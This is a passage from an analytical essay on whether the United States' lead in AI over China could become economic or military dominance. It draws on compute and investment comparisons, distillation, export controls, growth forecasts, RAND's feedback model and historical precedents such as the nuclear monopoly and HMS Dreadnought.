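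All of these ratios favour the United States by a wide margin, and I put more weight on that than on any one of them. They probably differ partly over chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Five American companies owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025, but that figure measures ownership rather than use. The ratio may be even higher between individual laboratories. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American laboratories' advantage at ten to a hundred times.

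China cannot soon make up the difference itself. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) projected that, even under very generous assumptions, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

The gap in money is just as large. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though these figures leave out much of the Chinese state's spending. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing last year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

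The two countries are much closer in research, and in some respects China is ahead. These are the AI Index's figures, except for computing power, which is the AI Futures Project's:

| Yardstick | United States | China | US ÷ China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Share of world AI computing power | about 75% | about 15% | 5 |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |
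| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | 1.1 |
| Share of all AI papers, 2024 | 7.6% | 17.8% | 0.4 |

In 2021 the United States had 64 of the 100 most cited AI papers and China had 33. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours, and more and more of them stay there to work. This weakens one of the ways American laboratories used to pull ahead, though it does not set them back immediately.

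### How the follower keeps up

A lead of only half a year is surprisingly small for five or sixteen times the computing power. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that, based on computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind.

Imitation makes up at least part of the difference. In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions, records its answers and, if possible, its reasoning, and trains its own model to reproduce them. Anthropic says Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of distilling models deliberately and aggressively. The House committees describe proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats distillation as one of several ways around a chip shortage,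 along with smuggling chips and renting them abroad.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as quadrupling Chinese companies' chips would. This fits the other figures suspiciously well, because if China should be 13 months behind but is six and a half months behind, distillation would explain the whole difference, without any contribution from good engineering or published research. Kyle Chan, testifying to the House committee on China in April 2026, argued that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese laboratories' papers. Several of those laboratories deny depending on distillation. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to export loopholes and distillation, but it competes with these laboratories and has an interest in stricter rules.

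Published methods help both countries. A Chinese team can read an American paper, and an American company can read DeepSeek's account of how it got more out of fewer chips. Open weights work mostly against China, since it is the Chinese companies that give their best models away. If one of them reached the frontier, American companies could download its model and build on it the same day. American companies already build on weaker Chinese models. The company behind the coding tool Cursor, for example, built its own model on one. China would have to stop publishing weights to keep a lead, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

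Theft of a closed model's weights would have a more sudden effect than any of these, because it would immediately remove the lag for that model. The thief would still have no more chips to run it on and would be no better at building the next one. The American accusations of 2026, however, mainly concern harvested answers rather than stolen weights. People who change employers also carry knowledge, especially of what did not work, which laboratories rarely publish. The size of this effect is unknown, because the migration figures show where researchers live but not how much knowledge they take with them.

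### What export controls had done by late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for years, but for much of that time China got around the restrictions on a large scale. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes the largest failure, in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for a company that turned out to be buying for Huawei. RAND estimates that the dies' combined computing power equals that of about a million H100s. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips provided 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If the middle of that range is right and Huawei managed to use most of its dies, well over half of China's computing power at the end of 2025 came from smuggled chips and the TSMC dies.

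Chinese companies also had legal ways to get computing power. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips, though Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off buying it. They bought over a million graphics cards that fall just under the legal limit and, above all, rented chips in other countries' data centres. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

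Stricter enforcement seems to work. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. In the autumn of 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing capacity abroad. As evidence of the effect, Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed new models for lack of chips and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region had spare capacity. In December, 80,000 Hours still described renting abroad as permitted, so the new rules appear to have restricted the practice without ending it.

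The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make computing about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, argues that China's progress on home-made hardware in 2026 casts doubt on the whole policy. Both can be partly right, since the controls have not kept China more than a year behind, but its lag would surely be shorter without them. The controls can also still limit China's computing power, because American chips will supply about two-thirds of it by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' figures.

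### Secrecy, faster research and pauses

A laboratory can also protect its lead through secrecy. Rivals can't distil a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use, and they learn less from a model whose reasoning is hidden. American companies have begun to hide their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026. But a company has to sell its model to earn anything from it, so the monopoly profits that leading-sector theorists look for come with exposure to copying. Secrecy also makes the lead harder to measure, because public rankings include only models that outsiders can test.

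AI that speeds up AI research is the most discussed way to keep a lead. If each country's research sped up as its own models improved, and nothing else affected its speed, the follower would go through the same stages as the leader, always seven months behind. The gap in capability would still grow, because each month would bring more progress than the last.

For the lag to grow as well, the follower must take longer than the leader to get through the same stage. It might, since a country with a fifth of the computing power can run fewer automated researchers and experiments. If the leader covers some stretch of progress in 12 months, and the follower starts seven months later and takes 24, the follower finishes 19 months behind. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models already speed up their own research. These claims are self-reported, and because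 they come from both American and Chinese companies, they do not show that the lead is growing.

A leader can also deliberately give up part of its lead. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and in September the Wall Street Journal reported that safety concerns had led the company to shelve a release planned for October. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead. The effect of a delayed release is harder to measure, because it reduces the publicly visible lead while the company may keep using the model internally. It also denies rivals a new model to distil. If copying is as important to Chinese laboratories as American officials say, an American pause would slow them too, and the lead would shrink by less than the length of the pause.

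### Months against decades

A seven-month lag is less than a twentieth of the time the fast-growing challenger in the earlier example needed to overtake the dominant state.

But a short lag can persist. The United States has led Epoch's index continuously since 2023, nearly four years, because its companies had a newer model each time China matched the previous one.

Whether they can go on doing so for thirty years depends mostly on chips and the money to buy them. The advantage in these is larger than in the models themselves, and rivals can't copy a chip factory the way they can imitate a model, by querying it and training on its answers. Still, thirty years is a very long time in this industry. The AI Futures Project expects national shares of computing power to stay about the same through 2027, but a power transition theorist would want a forecast that runs to 2050.

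## Could an AI lead become economic dominance, and how fast?

A seven-month lead in AI models would matter much more to power transition theory if it made the leader's economy grow faster than its rival's for many years. How many years depends on the difference between their growth rates. If R is the leader's GDP divided by the follower's, the time it takes to move from one ratio (R0) to another (R1) is

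years = ln(R1 ÷ R0) ÷ (leader's growth rate − follower's growth rate),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that two economies start out equal and the leader's ends up 25% larger. The follower then has 80% of the leader's output, which is the lower edge of the parity band.

| Leader's advantage in growth | Years to a 25% margin |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year | 45 |
| 1 point a year | 22 |
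| 3 points a year | 7 |
| 10 points a year | 2 |

If an AI lead added half a percentage point a year to the leader's growth advantage, it would shift power about as slowly as the changes in population and industry that Organski described. If it added ten points, the follower would fall below the range that counts as parity within a few years.

The IMF, however, expects China's economy to grow 2.2 percentage points faster than America's in 2026. China's output at market exchange rates is about 65% of America's. If that growth gap persisted and prices and exchange rates held steady, China would reach 80%, the bottom of the band, in about ten years. If AI added half a point to American growth and nothing to Chinese growth, it would take 13 years, and with a full point it would take 18. To keep China below the band for good, AI would have to add at least 2.2 points more to American growth than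 to Chinese growth.

### Forecasts of AI's effect on growth

The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a paper by the White House's economists, collects forecasts of how much AI will raise GDP. The lowest is from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and the highest is from Robin Hanson, who asked in 2001 what would happen if machines could do every task that people do. Forecasts from the investment bank Goldman Sachs and a 2024 working paper by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues fall in between. The last column below shows how long a country would take to open a 25% margin over its rival if it got the whole gain and the rival got nothing, a very generous assumption.

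| Forecast | Effect of AI | Points of growth a year | Years to a 25% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | GDP 0.9% to 1.6% higher after 10 years | 0.09 to 0.16 | 140 to 250 |
| Goldman Sachs | GDP 7% higher after 10 years | 0.7 | 33 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | GDP 20% to 45% higher after 10 years | 1.8 to 3.7 | 6 to 12 |
| Hanson | GDP grows by 45% every year | over 40 | less than 1 |

For comparison, the Council cites an estimate that the computer and internet revolution had raised American GDP by about 14% by 2010. If that gain took 25 years, it added about half a percentage point to annual growth.

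These forecasters disagree about how much of an economy's work AI can do and how much cheaper it makes that work. IMF economists, writing for the Japanese research institute RIETI, describe Acemoglu as cautious because he expects AI to do worse on complex tasks that depend on context. They contrast him with Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who think AI will also speed up the discovery of new ideas.

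The answer is very sensitive to the estimate of how much labour AI saves. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework but changes this estimate. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of progress in AI models cut the time people needed by 8%. Putting this into the framework gives productivity growth of about 20% over ten years, more than ten times Acemoglu's figure. The calculation assumes that AI stays cheap enough to be worth using on all the tasks it can help with, and that the mix of tasks in the economy doesn't change. The 8% also comes from the kind of office work that AI does best, so 20% is probably too high for the economy as a whole, unless faster scientific research (which the calculation leaves out) makes up the difference.

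Hanson's number applies to a different kind of economy, one in which machines can do all the work. Such an economy can add workers by building them, so output can grow as fast as factories can make more machines. If some of the work still needs people, that work eventually limits how fast the whole economy can grow. The AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner also thinks such growth is possible. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites his scenario in which growth reaches 30% a year or more by the end of the decade.

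The same paper quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone but expects GDP to grow only about 5% a year until then. People can therefore agree that AI will become extremely capable and still disagree sharply about GDP growth.

### The 2026 survey of economists

The best evidence on what economists think comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting, and 401 members of the public.

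The economists expected AI to advance considerably by 2030. On average, they gave a 47% chance to a "moderate" scenario, in which AI could complete five-day programming tasks and run research laboratories semi-autonomously. They gave a further 14% to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people.

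Yet they expected American growth to stay near its historical trend of about 2.5% a year until 2050. Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist forecast only 3.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that the American economy would then be 25% larger in 2050 than under the ordinary forecast (the one-point row of the first table). But this figure compares two forecasts for the United States. In a world of rapid AI progress, China would probably have good AI too, so the American gain relative to China would be smaller.

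The economists gave several reasons for expecting so little. Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to raise productivity, and people would remain a bottleneck in some industries. Power stations, chips and data centres take years to build. Populations are ageing, and trade wars could offset part of the gain. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained growth of 10% a year. The 20% of respondents who forecast the fastest growth mostly expected AI to make scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

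I find 3.5% surprisingly low for a world in which robots can do nearly all factory work. The lack of any precedent for double-digit growth is good evidence about economies that depend on human labour, but the economy in the rapid scenario largely doesn't. The economists weren't very confident either, and their 80% range for growth in 2050 in that scenario went from 1% to 7%. A country growing at 7% would open a 25% margin over one growing at 2.5% in five years.

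They were also asked about a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the US government would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure. They thought it would add 0.2 percentage points to growth by 2030. If none of that extra growth spilled over to China, the US would need more than a century to reach a 25% margin.

### The difference between two countries

The economic value of an AI lead depends on how much more the leader gains than the follower, so it can't be measured from forecasts for the world or the United States alone. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimated in an IMF working paper, *The Global Impact of AI*, that AI's effect on growth in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. They considered how much of each economy AI can affect, how well prepared the country is, and whether it can get the necessary data and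 technology.

China, though, has most of the advantages that poor countries lack, and the asset manager Amundi places it among the leaders in preparedness for AI. The difference between the United States and China should therefore be smaller than the difference the IMF reports between rich and poor countries.

The expected growth gains are small in any case. In October 2025 the head of the IMF said that AI would add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points to global growth (China Daily, 2025). If the United States gained 0.8 points a year and China gained half as much, the 0.4-point difference would take 56 years to produce a 25% margin.

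There is still little evidence on which countries are gaining from AI. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, compared 16 industries in 56 economies and found that those relying on knowledge and skilled labour gained the most from AI. It links the gains to a country's digital infrastructure, regulation and skills. But it measured growth between 2022 and 2023, when hardly any companies had reorganised their work around AI. The recovery from the pandemic, or something else, may have helped the same industries.

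The transformative scenario of Benzell and colleagues implies that the United States would grow 1.6 percentage points a year faster than China up to 2050, though not because it had better AI systems.

### Output, productivity and adoption by 2026

By 2026, AI had clearly raised investment, one component of American GDP. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. In the third quarter, investment in computers and software was still 16.5% higher than a year earlier. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026) describes a "two-speed expansion" in which industries close to AI grew quickly while construction and manufacturing lagged.

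The Council thinks the AI building boom seems to rule out the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on GDP, but this conclusion is premature. Investment counts towards GDP whether or not it later proves profitable, and its contribution disappears if companies build nothing the next year. Acemoglu's forecast is mainly about how AI will affect production over ten years. The boom is weak evidence of that, though it does show that investors expect AI to be very useful.

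Productivity would be better evidence, but it responds late. The Council itself notes that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology that companies had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. It therefore relies on adoption as an early sign, and the figures for adoption vary enormously with the question:

- About 10% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2025, up from less than 4% in 2023, according to the Census Bureau.
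- About 45% of businesses were paying for an AI subscription, according to the payments company Ramp.
- In 2024, 78% of organisations used AI in some way, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

The Census Bureau's figure has since risen from 10%, probably in part because the survey question changed. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) reported in August that 22% of American firms used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier. At that rate, it would take about another five years for half of American firms to use AI.

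For China, the Council compares investment, models and computing power with America's but gives no estimate of AI's effect on output. It does report that the Chinese public sector spent an estimated $56 billion on AI in 2025. Adding this to the $12.4 billion of private investment reported earlier would cut the American advantage in spending from 23 to one to about four to one. (The two figures may overlap, and this leaves out American public spending.)

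AI use is also spread much more evenly across the world than AI development. Only 19% of visits to ChatGPT in November 2025 came from the United States, and middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's generative AI use in 2024. If American companies sell their best models abroad, the countries that buy them get much of the productivity benefit. China has mostly had to use its own models, but those are only months behind.

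### RAND's model of a lead that feeds on itself

All these forecasts treat the growth advantage as fixed. An AI lead would be much more dangerous for a follower if the advantage grew with the lead. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) tries to work out when this would happen. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which a lead keeps widening through its own economic effects, until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. The term refers to a gap in resources, which the leading country might never use to coerce anyone.

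The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and four gaps between them:

- **Technology:** how good the AI systems are.
- **Deployment:** how much work the economy gives to AI.
- **Hardware:** how much AI the country's chips, data centres and power supply can run.
- **Capital:** how much other equipment and infrastructure each country has.

The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means equality and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. The income gap is 30% of the capital gap plus 70% of the combined technology and deployment gaps. If investors respond quickly, the capital gap grows to match the technology and deployment gaps combined, and the income gap equals the same sum.

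Each gap affects the others. When a country uses AI widely, it learns how to make AI better. Better AI is worth using more widely. A richer country can buy more hardware, which lets it run more AI. Other forces close the gaps, because followers copy technology, adopt it themselves and build their own data centres. Leaving out the head start and assuming that hardware is plentiful, the two central equations are

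yearly change in the technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

yearly change in the deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap.

The number a is negative if copying closes the technology gap, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen it. (A value of −0.14 would halve the gap in five years.) The number d is always negative in Sytsma's simulations. The numbers b and c measure the loop between learning and use. A lead fades only if

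a + d < 0 and a × d > b × c.

Suppose that a and d are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year if the other did not exist. Their product is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If b and c are both 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the lead grows very fast, even though rivals keep copying the technology. A lead can therefore drive its own growth without AI that improves AI.

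A shortage of hardware changes the condition. The leader can't use its better AI more widely than its chips allow, so the loop between learning and use weakens. A slower loop replaces it, in which higher income pays for more hardware, more hardware allows wider use, and wider use improves the technology. Scarce chips therefore protect the follower only as long as the leader can't add enough hardware to overcome the shortage. In one of Sytsma's examples, the lead would grow if hardware were unlimited but shrinks because hardware is scarce. If the leader in that example spent twice as much of its extra income on hardware, the lead would grow.

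Slow investment in other kinds of capital makes less difference. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the widening of the income gap but can't prevent it.

### How often the lead becomes decisive

Nobody knows these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and each run covered 20 years. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for economies where investment adjusts quickly, and the second is for those where it adjusts slowly.

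| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows to less than 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 34% / 38% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 27% / 33% | 53% / 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 23% / 34% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 16% / 21% | 62% / 58% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly affects whether the lead grows at all. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the middle column's runs, by contrast, the average income ratio after 20 years is 1.3, just outside the parity band.

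These percentages reflect the range Sytsma chose for the number a, so one shouldn't read them as probabilities. He drew a evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive in 62.5% of draws, and whenever it is positive the lead can't fade. The range therefore guarantees that the lead will grow in most runs. He based the upper limit on work about AI that automates AI research, and on the simplifying assumptions that half of software progress matters for the economy's technology and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying. Lowering that limit would change the table considerably.

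The extreme cases depend almost entirely on this range:

| What drives the lead to 100-fold | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI speeds up AI progress | 1,942 | 96% |
| Income pays for hardware | 80 | 4% |
| Learning and use reinforce each other | 2 | less than 1% |

Where better AI speeds up its own progress, the leader takes about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and longer in the other cases. Sytsma concludes that an explosion in AI's abilities is sufficient but not necessary for dominance. This is logically correct, but dominance without such an explosion is rare in his simulations.

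The head starts are also much larger than they sound. With average settings and quick investment, a three-month lead in technology and deployment would by itself make the leader's income about 28% higher than the follower's. That gap would take two equal economies out of the parity band before the feedback had time to matter. The United States has had a lead of about seven months in real AI models, and no such income gap has resulted.

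### When the follower can still respond

Sytsma also tested how the follower could respond once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains, which slows research and data-centre construction. In "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards and purchasing rules to try to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table shows how often each response kept the gap below 100-fold for the rest of the 20 years.

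| Response | Better AI speeds up AI progress | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed, it still gave the follower an average of 1.3 more years in the first column and 6.9 in the second. Acting earlier helped, especially where AI sped up its own progress. In those cases, strong denial prevented the 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time if the follower used it early enough. The encouraging results in the second column come from only about 80 runs.

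In the real rivalry, the follower would find denial difficult because the leader is currently the one restricting access to chips. China has some leverage over materials, since it produces most of the world's gallium, which chipmakers need. But in power transition theory, a country that waits until its rival's output is five times its own has waited far too long, because it left the parity band long before then.

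### What the RAND model assumes

The most important assumption is that AI can replace human labour perfectly. Sytsma models artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task a person can. If some work still needs people, as it does with today's systems, adding more AI to the rest brings smaller and smaller gains. In an appendix, he shows algebraically that this weakens the feedback while human labour remains important, but doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive advantage.

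Several other assumptions make it easier for the lead to grow without limit. The model's parameters are fixed, so the follower doesn't copy harder as it falls further behind. Sytsma acknowledges that if it did, the gap would become very large but remain finite. The economies produce a single good, and the model leaves out most trade between them. It also assumes that AGI does what its operators want, and that the follower forms no alliances and starts no war.

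Other assumptions could understate the leader's advantage. For example, the leader in the model can't attract skilled immigrants from the follower or charge monopoly prices. The model helps identify which feedbacks to look for, but it can't be used to estimate how likely dominance is. Sytsma recommends tracking how fast AI spreads through an economy, how much of the proceeds goes into hardware, and how much developers learn from users.

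### Growth that keeps accelerating

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative, Tom Davidson makes a simpler argument for a similar possibility. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. After AGI, he argues, an economy could spend its output on more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, so the larger of two economies would grow faster.

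He illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t),

where Y0 is an economy's starting output, t is time, and k sets how strongly growth responds to size. At any moment the economy's growth rate is k times its output. With starting outputs of 1 and 0.8, a little algebra gives

ratio = 1.25 × (1 − 0.8kt) ÷ (1 − kt).

| kt | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
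| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 |

Suppose that the leader grows by 3% a year at the start, so k is 0.03. The ratio reaches 1.5 after 17 years, 3.5 after 30 and 26 after 33. It changes little in the first half of that period, and most of the change comes in the last few years. If the leader starts at 10% a year, the whole process takes about ten years. The formula gives infinite output at kt = 1, so it must stop applying before then.

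Under the formula, a larger economy has the advantage, and China's economy is larger than the American one at purchasing power parity. An American lead in AI would therefore have to make the American economy larger, or give it a higher k, before accelerating growth could favour the United States.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that if the United States produces a quarter of the world's output and the other countries trade with each other, they form an economy three times as large and will outgrow it. A single country therefore needs more than half of the world's output before it can leave everyone else behind. For the United States, going from 26% to 50% means raising the ratio of its output to everyone else's from 0.35 to 1. That would take 35 years if its economy grew 3 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's, and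 about ten years if it grew 10 points faster.

He considers it plausible that AI could take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share increased eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar change would raise the American share to about 70%. The comparison is weak because Britain started from a tiny share and its rise took generations. An alliance is a better route to a majority, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

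His second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from ASML, a Dutch company, and the United States would take years to replace them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. But if the economy then doubled every year, the leader would recover in under two years, so it might accept the loss. It could also cut off trade with its rivals gradually, or threaten to do so to get favourable terms. That answer works only if growth is already extremely fast. At ordinary growth rates, no elected government would accept such a loss for a distant advantage.

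He also wonders whether a group of countries that outgrew the rest would set a bad precedent. If countries with 51% of output can outgrow the others, half of that group could later do the same to its own partners. He doesn't think this concern would stop a single country, or an alliance with a shared ideology, from trying to outgrow the rest.

### Copying

Davidson finds most convincing the objection that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can imitate them, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. If the leader sells access to its AI, rivals can train their own models on its outputs (distillation), and if it sells robots, rivals can take them apart to learn how they work.

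Commercial incentives make this worse for the leader. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. German workers might follow an American AI system's instructions to build better robots in a German factory. Those robots, and the next generation they helped build, would be in Germany. If several American companies competed for the business, the German factory owners might keep most of the profit.

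Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. The government would have to forbid profitable sales and make its own citizens poorer in the short run. He thinks the most likely version of this effort is an alliance around the United States that extends today's controls on chips to keep authoritarian countries behind. He is unsure whether any country would make the effort.

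Suppose two countries are the same size and the follower copies everything the leader does, but seven months late. The follower's economy is then always where the leader's was seven months ago, so the leader is ahead by seven months of economic growth.

| Growth in both countries | Leader's margin |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | 1.7% |
| 10% a year | 5.7% |
| 30% a year | 17% |
| 47% a year | 25% |
| 100% a year | 50% |

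With complete copying, a seven-month lead would take two equal economies out of the parity band only if both were growing by at least 47% a year, and the margin would shrink as soon as growth slowed. Davidson suggests that a leader could keep its margin by claiming the energy and materials of the solar system while it was still ahead. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

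## Could an AI lead become military dominance without a larger economy?

Even if copying kept two countries' economies about level, the one with better AI might still be much stronger in a war. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted four years, from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. That is about seven times as long as the present AI lag.

### The nuclear monopoly

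The nuclear monopoly gave the United States less influence than one might expect. In 1948 communists seized power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded to the blockade with an airlift. One reason for American caution was that the country had only about nine bombs in 1946 and fifty in 1948. The monopoly also ended sooner than the Americans expected. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but Soviet spies had obtained the American design and Soviet engineers copied it.

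In *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, Kugler and Zagare (1990) set out how Organski's school understands nuclear weapons. They propose that these weapons made war far more destructive but did not change how leaders decide whether to fight. Leaders still compare what they would gain or lose from war with what they would gain or lose without it. A dominant state benefits from the existing order, so it has little reason to attack a rival while it is much stronger. On this account, the United States was satisfied with the existing order and so did not exploit its nuclear monopoly.

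That is probably part of the explanation. But the Soviet Union did not attack China in the 1960s either, when China's nuclear force was new and small, and Kugler and Zagare argue that the Soviet Union cannot have been a satisfied power. They use the case against other theorists, who can only attribute the peace to luck, but satisfaction does not easily explain it either.

The other theorists belong to the classical school of deterrence, which goes back to Bernard Brodie's work in 1946. They think a war can be too destructive for anyone to start, and that rough equality keeps the peace once each side can do more damage than the other will accept.

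The two schools disagree about whether giving in to a rival could ever seem almost as bad as a nuclear war. Suppose a state expects to lose 900 units of value in a nuclear war and 850 by giving in, so it gives in. A new technology then cuts its expected loss in a war to 800. Organski's school would reason that the state may now fight, because it would lose less that way. A classical theorist who thinks no state will start a war in which it expects to lose more than 500 would expect it to keep giving in.

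Kugler and Zagare therefore think that a technological breakthrough can upset deterrence even between states that can destroy each other. They cite American presidents' worries about "missile gaps" since Kennedy, and Mikhail Gorbachev's strong opposition to the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme. This evidence shows that leaders worry about small advantages, but not that they would go to war over one. Kang and Kugler (2023) still base their model of nuclear deterrence on power transition theory, and see the danger in a dissatisfied nuclear state that comes under threat.

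The argument implies that a laboratory breakthrough in AI might produce the behaviour that the theory attributes to changes in power, even though the breakthrough is not power by the school's usual measure.

Adding nuclear weapons to an index doesn't solve this. As noted earlier, including them as a seventh component barely changes the CINC, a result that Fisunoglu and colleagues take from Charles Doran (1991). The effect would have been larger during the American nuclear monopoly. If the American score was 0.30 and the Soviet score 0.17 (illustrative figures), adding a seventh component in which the United States had 100% would have changed them to 0.40 and 0.15. But a country's share of the world's warheads is a poor measure of what it gains from having them. North Korea has perhaps 50 of about 12,000, which would add 0.0006 to its score.

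### If nuclear weapons made size matter less

James Fearon uses North Korea to argue, contrary to Organski's school, that a country can deter a great power without a large population or economy. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, starts from the fact that nuclear weapons can destroy a country's cities before anyone has defeated its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population, 2% of China's and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a state would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally, but now even the United States cannot safely invade North Korea.

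Fearon compares older great-power conflicts to wrestling matches, in which size and strength matter most. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, where each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can outbid a richer one if it cares more about what is at stake.

Other scholars doubt that nuclear weapons changed so much. The United States and the Soviet Union kept spending heavily on their forces and looking for an advantage long after each could destroy the other. The American nuclear monopoly does not show whether a technological lead can bring military dominance without a larger economy, because the United States also had by far the largest economy at the time. The Soviet Union is a better test, because it became a military equal of the United States with a much smaller economy, although it also had a very large army.

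If Organski's school is right, a state with a larger economy can eventually turn it into superiority over any rival, and an AI lead matters mainly if it contributes to that. If Fearon is right, even enormous economic growth from AI would not let the United States overthrow the government of a nuclear rival. To gain that kind of dominance, it would have to remove the rival's ability to retaliate.

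### The Dreadnought

A technical lead can also reduce the value of what the leader already has. In 1906 Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with steam turbines and ten heavy guns of the same calibre. It was so much faster and better armed than earlier battleships that it made them nearly obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. Germany had no comparable ship in service until 1909, but it now had to match only Britain's new ships instead of a fleet that had taken decades to build. Britain stayed ahead by building more dreadnoughts than Germany did, which took shipyards and taxes. (The American and Japanese navies were already working on similar ships, so Britain's older fleet might have lost its value anyway.)

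The United States could face the same problem. It has far more large aircraft carriers than China, and if AI made cheap drones good at finding and sinking them, China would no longer need to catch up in carriers.

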